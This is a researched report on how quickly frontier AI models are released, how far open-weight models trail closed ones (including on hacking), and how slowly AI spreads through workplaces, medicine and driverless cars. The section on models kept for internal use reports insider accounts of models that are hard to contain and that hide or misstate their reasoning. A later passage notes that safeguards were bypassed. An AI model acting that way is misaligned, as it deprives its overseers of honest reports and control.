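Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete attacks without human help. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. These organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. But according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them by September.

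In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. When its filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. So the public got most of the new model's abilities two months after Mythos Preview appeared, but not the one that had worried Anthropic. Governments can also add delays. Three days after the launch, the US government cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew it from all customers and restored access on 1 July.

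### Models kept for internal use

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Internal tests have shown these models to be very hard to contain or control, and some appear to hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

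OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the pre-training of one recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figures for how many employees share these doubts or how long any model has waited. The article is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute, but not of how much the release lag has grown. If the companies do hold models back, the delay will be easy to miss, because a list of released models leaves out those with the longest waits. Public charts would also understate progress, as Mowshowitz thinks they already do for Anthropic.

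People can use some of a model's results without access to the model. In November 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can build on the proof even though they can't use the model. The same would be true of a new material, but not of services such as programming help, where each customer needs the model to do something different.

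### How fast do open-weight models catch up?

Even if a developer withholds a model, another company may soon publish one that is just as capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index that allows comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

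Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The gap has not steadily grown or shrunk. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI calculated the gap for each day and found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

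The gap can swing widely over shorter periods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 a month later. The two analyses use different tests, but R1 was also a reasoning model and V3 was not. A trend line could therefore show open-weight models catching up if it starts in December 2024, or falling behind if it starts in January 2025.

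Open-weight models appear to trail by more on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

One reason for the difference between three months and six or seven months is that closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in the spring of 2026. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April, it saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing. After a jump like this, open-weight models fall another day behind each day until one of them makes the same jump.

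The estimates also count different models. Raschka includes only closed models that the public could use. A comparison that included Mythos Preview would count from April, two months before Fable 5 came out. Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

The measured gap also depends on the test. The LessWrong post puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder to train towards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. AISI's overall gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025, but the newest open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, had not matched the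 April jump.

Part of the difference may be unrelated to hacking. In Epoch's four-month average, an open-weight model counts as caught up if it could plausibly be as good as the closed one, given the uncertainty in the scores. If its best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average rises to six months. That rule is closer to Raschka's but gives about twice the lag he found, though Epoch used a different index and an earlier part of the year. The two headline figures are therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are twice as far behind on hacking as on everything else.

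A constant lag in months also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every D months, and open models lag closed models by L months, then closed models can finish tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. With the same lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be 2.3.

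These gaps limit how much time a developer can gain by withholding a model. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Other developers could take longer to catch up in the future, because some improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger ones, which they can't do if those models are used only inside the companies that made them. Published gaps would not show this longer delay, since they are measured from the best model with known scores, and other models may be stronger.

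## How long do released models take to change how people and firms work?

By February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, half of American employees were using AI at work at least occasionally. At the current pace, daily use will reach half of employees about seven years after the launch. Workers still use generative AI, which produces text, code or images, for only about one working hour in sixteen. It has spread faster than personal computers did, but there is little sign yet that better models are speeding up its adoption at work.

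### From occasional use to profit

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading often mean different things by "use". It can mean having tried AI once, using it every day or relying on it for most tasks. None of these guarantees that the user's employer earns more.

The polling company Gallup asks employed US adults how often they use AI in their role, with answers ranging from "daily" to "never", according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). A typical round has about 23,000 respondents and a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The August 2025 figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the August 2026 figures come from Gallup's running tracker.

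| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Growth in the odds | Half of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | 1.4 times | February 2026 |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | 1.6 times | Spring 2028 |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 1.7 times | Autumn 2029 |

The first date in the last column is a measurement reported in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. The other two are projections that assume adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, on which the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year. A forecast from two rounded figures is crude, and the true ceiling may be lower because some jobs have little need for AI. On these figures, the adoption lag from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is just over three years for occasional use, about five and a half for use several times a week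 and almost seven for daily use.

How often people use AI still does not show how much of their work involves it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure this with the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the basic question as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Further questions cover how often and for how long. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of working hours it assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

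In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did regularly and which of those they used generative AI for. For two-fifths of tasks, more than 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

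The effect on profit is harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has improved their own productivity. But only 37% attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The 37% figure doesn't distinguish large gains from trivial ones. The sample also leans towards big companies, with 36% of the 1,719 respondents working at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

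### Why surveys of firms disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys of AI adoption at the end of 2025. Their estimates range from 18% to 78%, and they measure different things. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A Federal Reserve survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

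These results are compatible. For example, an economy could have nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 210. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 28% of all workers use it, and 70% of workers work for a firm that has adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Census data, with the same 18% of firms using AI, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

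Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed those words to "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17% because firms could now count AI used in marketing or accounting. Several early papers had taken the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

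The Census question has since changed again. After an executive order, the Bureau began asking in October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison gives all three versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In the first months of the new wording, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). At the end of 2025 the figure was 10 or 11%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but the change in wording is another reason to treat later figures with care.

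The last figures under the old name are therefore the best to use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* takes them from the Census data: 17.3% of US businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Willison calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees over the latest six surveys.

Payment records give a higher number. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, counting any business with at least one subscription that month. The data come from customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, and these customers may not resemble American business as a whole.

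### Users and revenue

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom roughly 50 million paid. Revenue has since grown much faster than the number of people using AI at work. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold, while the share of US employees who use AI daily grew 1.6-fold.

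New customers abroad and sales won from competitors account for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from customers who already used AI and now use far more of it, as OpenAI's own researchers do with their coding agents. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how many firms have changed how they work, though it tracks demand from the heaviest users well.

### Computers, the internet and generative AI

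*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the closest comparison with earlier technologies. Its survey copied the wording of a government survey from October 1984, which asked employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% of workers did. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 27% used generative AI for their job. The version later published in *Management Science* has higher estimates of AI use and concludes that adoption at work has been faster than for the PC.

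The 1984 question covered every kind of computer, so the 25% includes people using terminals connected to older, larger machines. PCs themselves had spread less, which strengthens the case that generative AI has spread faster. The starting dates are more debatable. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, would make PC adoption look even slower, but generative AI adoption would also look slower if counted from 2020, when developers got access to GPT-3.

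The gap is wider when personal use counts as well. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures each technology's adoption from the release of its first mass-market product. The internet took about five years, and PCs about 12, to reach roughly the level of use that generative AI had in August 2024. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that weekly use of ChatGPT alone rose from 10% to 30% of the US population in about six months.

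Rapid early adoption does not guarantee that a technology will keep spreading quickly. After its first mass-market product, the internet took five years to reach roughly the level of adoption that generative AI reached in under two, and then about 15 more to reach 75% of people. PCs had reached 66% twenty years after their first mass-market product.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore price and hours of use. A PC cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Bick and his co-authors also suggest that low cost and ease of use may explain the difference. Among people who used generative AI for work in 2024, only 32% used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, and 21% used it for less than 15 minutes. There is no equally good record of how long people used their computers in 1984, so nobody can tell whether hours of use have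 also grown faster for AI than they did for PCs.

### Adoption lags were shrinking before AI

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption had been getting shorter for two centuries before ChatGPT. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of this lag for 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A technology invented ten years after another had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter.

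They define "adoption" as a technology's arrival in a country, which can come decades before most people there use it. Their data also end in 2003, so they cannot show a lag of more than about 20 years for the internet. The same problem of unfinished cases makes the newest technologies look somewhat faster than they were. It cannot explain the whole trend, because lags began to shorten among technologies that had a century or more to spread.

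Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between when technologies arrive in rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively those countries use them had widened. So there is a long history of technologies arriving quickly but not being used intensively.

Adoption lags have been shrinking for a long time, which weakens the claim that AI's growing capability is what shortens them. They have shrunk partly because new technologies can run on equipment people already own, as chatbots do on phones. The internet likewise reached many homes through existing PCs and telephone lines, and social networks later spread quickly without exponential growth in capability.

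### Why productivity trails adoption

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors in a 1990 essay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

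The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to be near a central shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed and build on a single storey. But this required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and an owner whose old factory still worked had good reason to wait. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and they didn't supply more than half until the early 1920s. American manufacturing productivity surged in that decade, about 40 years after the power stations opened.

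Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this idea into the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. A firm that adopts a powerful technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganised data. National statistics count the hours staff spend on this work but mostly leave out what they create. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it moves some of them to redesigning its work around AI.

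| Year | Staff on redesign | Output of each other worker | Measured output | Output including redesign, valued at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 94 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.04 | 101 | 104 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.10 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity first falls by 6%, although nobody has become less productive. It later rises by 9% in a single year, when the true gain is only 6%. Plotted over time, measured productivity therefore forms a J shape, dipping before it climbs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, if such hidden investment in computer hardware and software were counted, US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure.

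Kristina McElheran and colleagues found this dip for AI in Census data on US manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021 lost productivity at first, and early adopters later tended to grow faster. Most of that AI was older than ChatGPT and controlled or inspected physical production, so the dip may be smaller for office work.

The J-curve can also become an excuse for poor returns, because a technology that never pays off looks the same in its first years as one that pays off later. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. McKinsey's survey provides a little of this evidence. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of organisations that use AI are now scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier.

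### The newest productivity estimates

Bick and his co-authors ask people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Averaged over all workers, including those who do not use AI, the answers imply that it saved 2.2% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, up from 1.6% in late 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a similar question. Among people who had used AI at work that week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, and 15% said three to four hours.

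Estimating how much saved hours raise output requires an economic model. In their original paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming calculated that saving 1.4% of hours could raise productivity by 1.1%. Applying the same ratio to savings of 2.2% gives a productivity gain of about 1.7%, or roughly half a percentage point per year since ChatGPT's launch. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because people are poor judges of time saved, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed, and they may spend the saved time on something that adds nothing to output.

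Data on whole industries point the same way. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity has grown faster in recent years in industries that use AI more, and that the difference was similar in Europe and the United States. The study did not establish that AI was the cause, because industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted it sooner.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed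 their total employment, and that the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

These findings are consistent with the workers' reports. Few executives could detect a saving of 53 minutes per employee per week among the other causes of yearly changes in a firm's output. And if staff use the time to do better work or finish earlier, the saving will not appear in the accounts.

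Combining the two series from the Real-Time Population Survey gives a savings estimate of about 23 minutes per AI-assisted working hour in late 2024 and about 21 in the second quarter of 2026, even though the models improved enormously in between. Newer users may have easier jobs to speed up, or people may be using AI for tasks where it helps less. The survey may also miss work that agents do while their user is busy elsewhere. Still, the extra savings since 2024 seem to have come from more hours of use rather than larger savings per hour.

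### Two views of what sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. Workers have to learn what a tool does well and when to distrust it. Firms have to rearrange jobs, responsibilities and budgets, and where mistakes are dangerous, they also have to prove that a system is reliable enough. Courts, insurers and professional bodies have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. Better models do little to shorten most of these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

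McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion in the company's 2026 survey, writing that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. McKinsey has an interest in that conclusion because it sells advice on organisational change, but its data do show that change came more slowly than respondents expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14% said it had.

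On the other hand, AI could change work faster than earlier technologies did because it needs no new wiring or buildings, and people can give it instructions in plain language. One Useful Thing reports that legal and personnel staff at OpenAI have adopted agents at nearly the same rate as technical staff, and that people in other professions succeed about as often as software engineers when they use Claude Code for programming. OpenAI is not a typical employer, but a lack of technical training does not seem to have held its lawyers back.

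Unlike an electric motor, AI can help to install itself. A coding agent can connect a firm's old databases to a new system, convert its records and write the training material. How much this helps depends on how much of the delay is technical. If a firm needs eight months of technical work and 16 months of approvals, training and reorganisation, an agent that does the technical work ten times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to about 17. Even if the technical work took no time, the other steps would still take 16 months, so AI would have to shorten those too to reduce the delay further.

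New firms can avoid some of those steps because they have nothing to reorganise. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, and David describes a similar pattern with electric motors, which first benefited industries that were expanding and building new plants. If new firms take customers from existing ones, AI could therefore change an industry faster than its existing firms can reorganise.

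### Does better AI speed up adoption?

There are good reasons to expect people to adopt more capable models sooner. Griliches found that farmers adopted hybrid corn sooner where it was more profitable, and more capable models are more profitable to use for more tasks. People won't use a model that fails too often to be worth checking, however cheap it is. It is unclear how strong the effect of capability is compared with everything else that affects adoption.

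Adoption varies even when people have access to mostly the same models. In 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers, according to the St. Louis Fed. Its researchers attribute much of the difference to the mix of workers and to how firms are managed. Adoption also varies within the United States among people who do the same task. Bick and colleagues compared use with "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could help with each task, and found that the scores explain between 7% and 44% of the variation across tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more.

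This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but it is weaker evidence about change over time. If capability drives adoption, adoption should have sped up as models improved faster. In the year to September 2025, the share of US firms using AI under the old Census question rose by 3.9 percentage points, to about 9.6%. Under the new question, it rose by 7.3 points in the 11 months to October 2026. A logistic curve gets steeper as it climbs from a low level, even though the odds of use grow at a constant rate, so the odds are a better test of acceleration. They grew by about 75% in the first period and at an annual rate of about 65% in the second. The two questions are not strictly comparable, but these figures show no sign of acceleration among firms at a time when METR's time horizon was growing about tenfold a year.

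Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well, which would be difficult if each new model changed their plans. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed found that in late 2025 just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Their next forecast was less accurate. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), in the months to May 2026 between 20% and 23% expected to use AI within six months, and the actual share had passed that range by early October. Adoption could be starting to speed up, though the difference is only a couple of percentage points.

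The best evidence for acceleration comes from outside work. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that, in polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose only from 13% to 16% between February and August. Better models may be winning over individuals quickly while organisations hold back use at work, since people can change their own habits without an employer's permission. But the polls cannot separate the effect of better models from that of advertising, new phone features or familiarity.

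Familiarity with AI may strongly affect how much people use it. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, as if the effort of learning it once helped with other work too. If so, use would keep deepening for years even if models stopped improving, and a researcher who saw use and capability rise together could easily confuse the effect of familiarity with that of better models.

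A longer version of METR's trial, comparing two models, could test whether better models shorten the adoption lag. An employer could randomly assign teams either the newest model or one from a year earlier, give them all the same software and training, and record how many months each team took to use its model daily and for how many tasks. If better models shorten the lag, the teams with the newest one should reach daily use sooner. Companies that sell AI could make a similar comparison using their customer records. They could measure how long firms that signed up in 2024, 2025 and 2026 took to reach the same level of use, including firms that never reached it.

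Forecasts differ enough that ordinary surveys can help too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that executives surveyed between May and July 2026 expected only 4% of firms, on net, to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If the trend in Gallup's surveys continues, about 24% of employees will use AI daily at work by August 2027 and about 35% by August 2028. Figures well above these, especially in the occupations where models had improved most, would be the first good evidence that rising capability is shortening the time released models take to change work.

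## Has the wait shortened in medicine, driving and weather forecasting?

In medicine, driving and weather forecasting, somebody has to prove that an AI system works on patients, roads or storms before it can be used, whereas an office can try a new AI tool and drop it a week later. Weather services began using AI models about three years after the first promising ones appeared. Driverless cars took 15 years to go from a working prototype to a public service. AI has probably shortened the search for new drugs, but not the trials, and no AI-designed drug has yet won full approval in the United States.

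### One drug from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug. The company's software first ranked proteins that a drug might act on, using gene activity in diseased lungs, networks of interacting proteins, and the text of scientific papers and grant applications. An enzyme called TNIK, which nobody had studied as a drug target for this disease, ranked first. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones, then reworked them because liver enzymes broke the early versions down too quickly.

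Insilico Medicine chose its drug's target in 2019 and the molecule, or preclinical candidate, in February 2021, according to its *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The first volunteers took a tiny dose that November (Kyodo News PR Wire). *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (Insilico Medicine, 2022) puts the start of Phase I, which tests safety, in February 2022. Phase II, which looks for early signs of benefit in patients, started enrolling in April 2023 according to the company's first account, or in June according to its later *AI Meets IPF*. In September 2026, the company announced the first dose in Phase III, the larger trial that tests whether the drug works (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

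The table compares these dates with averages from *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024). The table measures each trial phase from its start to the start of the next step, because companies often start one phase before the previous one ends. It uses the study's method to calculate the averages for Phases II and III.

| Step | Rentosertib | Average drug |
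|---|---|---|
| Target to start of Phase I | 30 months | 31 months |
| Start of Phase I to start of Phase II | 14–16 months | 17 months |
| Start of Phase II to start of Phase III | 39–41 months | 27 months |
| Start of Phase III to application for approval | Under way | 26 months |
| Review by the regulator | Not started | 16 months |

Rentosertib took about seven years to reach Phase III, compared with just over six for the average drug. Most of the extra time came in the two years between the last Phase II patient's final visit, in August 2024, and the first Phase III dose.

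How much time AI saved before human trials depends on the comparison. Insilico went from target to candidate in 18 months, a step that the company says usually takes two and a half to four years. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years. By those figures, AI saved one to three and a half years. But Sertkaya and Berger's average for everything before human trials is 31 months, which leaves almost no saving. Their figure may be too low for this comparison because they count from the first synthesis of the compound, although they list target discovery as part of the stage.

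The drug still needs a Phase III trial because the Phase II trial was too small to show how well it works. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 245, so the drug may work well or hardly at all. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the new trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. Better software might help find those patients sooner, but it can't shorten the year over which doctors measure their lung function.

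### Faster discovery, slower queue

Suppose that discovery falls from four years to one and a half, while trials and review still take seven. Discovery is then 2.7 times as fast, but the total falls by only about 23%, from 11 years to eight and a half. Even if discovery took no time, the total would still be seven years, 36% less than at the start. By Amdahl's law, trials and review limit the overall gain, as code review does in software.

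Insilico designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed. Any drug that has reached Phase III will be similarly old, so we can't use it to judge how fast the models of 2026 find drugs. Insilico's newer programmes provide some evidence, reaching a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, after chemists have made and tested 60 to 200 molecules. That is at best a modest improvement on rentosertib's 18 months, even though general AI models improved greatly over the same period.

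Faster discovery also produces more drug candidates, which compete for the same trial sites, patients and money. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a toll booth where a fast car waits as long as a slow one. Insilico has named 31 candidates and has clearance to test 13 of them in people, but only rentosertib has entered Phase III, partly because the programmes are still young.

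AI could do more good by picking drugs that are more likely to work. In Sertkaya and Berger's figures, only 36% of drugs that enter Phase II go on to Phase III, and 8.5% of all candidates get from the laboratory to the market. If better targets doubled the Phase II pass rate, 17% would reach the market. No single drug would arrive sooner, but patients would wait less for a treatment that works because fewer candidates would fail. This benefit has not yet appeared in approvals, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists none as of October 2026. It also records that one early AI candidate failed in Phase IIa and another got no further than Phase I. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) conclude that AI is not yet driving drug development.

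The first approval of an AI-designed drug may come soon. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

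Trials need not take seven years, however. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine was first authorised in 2020, less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Companies and governments paid for factories before they knew the trial results, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. The disease was also spreading so fast that a trial of more than 40,000 people needed only months to collect enough infections to compare the two groups. With a slow lung disease, it takes longer to see whether a treatment works.

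### Medical devices with permission but few users

AI software that reads scans has had a much easier route to market than drugs have. Most of it needs no new clinical trial, because the FDA accepts evidence that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI.

Far fewer AI medical devices are in routine use than have been authorised. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims filed between January 2018 and June 2023. Regulators had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. The count misses software that hospitals buy from their own budgets without billing for each scan, and it is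 more than three years old. Even so, 10,000 claims is very few for a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

Payment explains some of the delay. The FDA authorised the first system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor in April 2018, but doctors had no dedicated billing code for such tests until 2021. A hospital also has to connect the software to its scanners and records, and decide who acts on the result.

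### From the desert races to paid taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. At that rate of progress, driverless taxis would have arrived before 2010.

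Google started its own project in 2009, with engineers from the leading race teams, and later turned it into the company Waymo. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 15 years after Stanford's win. Expansion has since sped up. Waymo served the public in three metropolitan areas at the end of 2024. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities, as Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports, or 13 metropolitan areas by the count of Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

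The best public data come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, rides double about every 20 months. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so at that pace Waymo accounts for roughly 0.04% of the total.

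Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in those three months, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about ten per million in the previous quarter. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so these figures can't be compared with police records of human crashes. In a fairer comparison in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company studied its own cars, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error, but the gap is large.

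### Why driverless cars spread slowly

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving to learn anything about them. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a company therefore has to drive this far without a death:

n = −ln(0.05) / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016, using the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo would need about two years at its current pace in California alone. Minor collisions are far more frequent than deaths, so a single quarter was enough to show that their rate had fallen.

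Miles driven by last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's version, so a company that frequently changes its system has to argue that the old record still applies.

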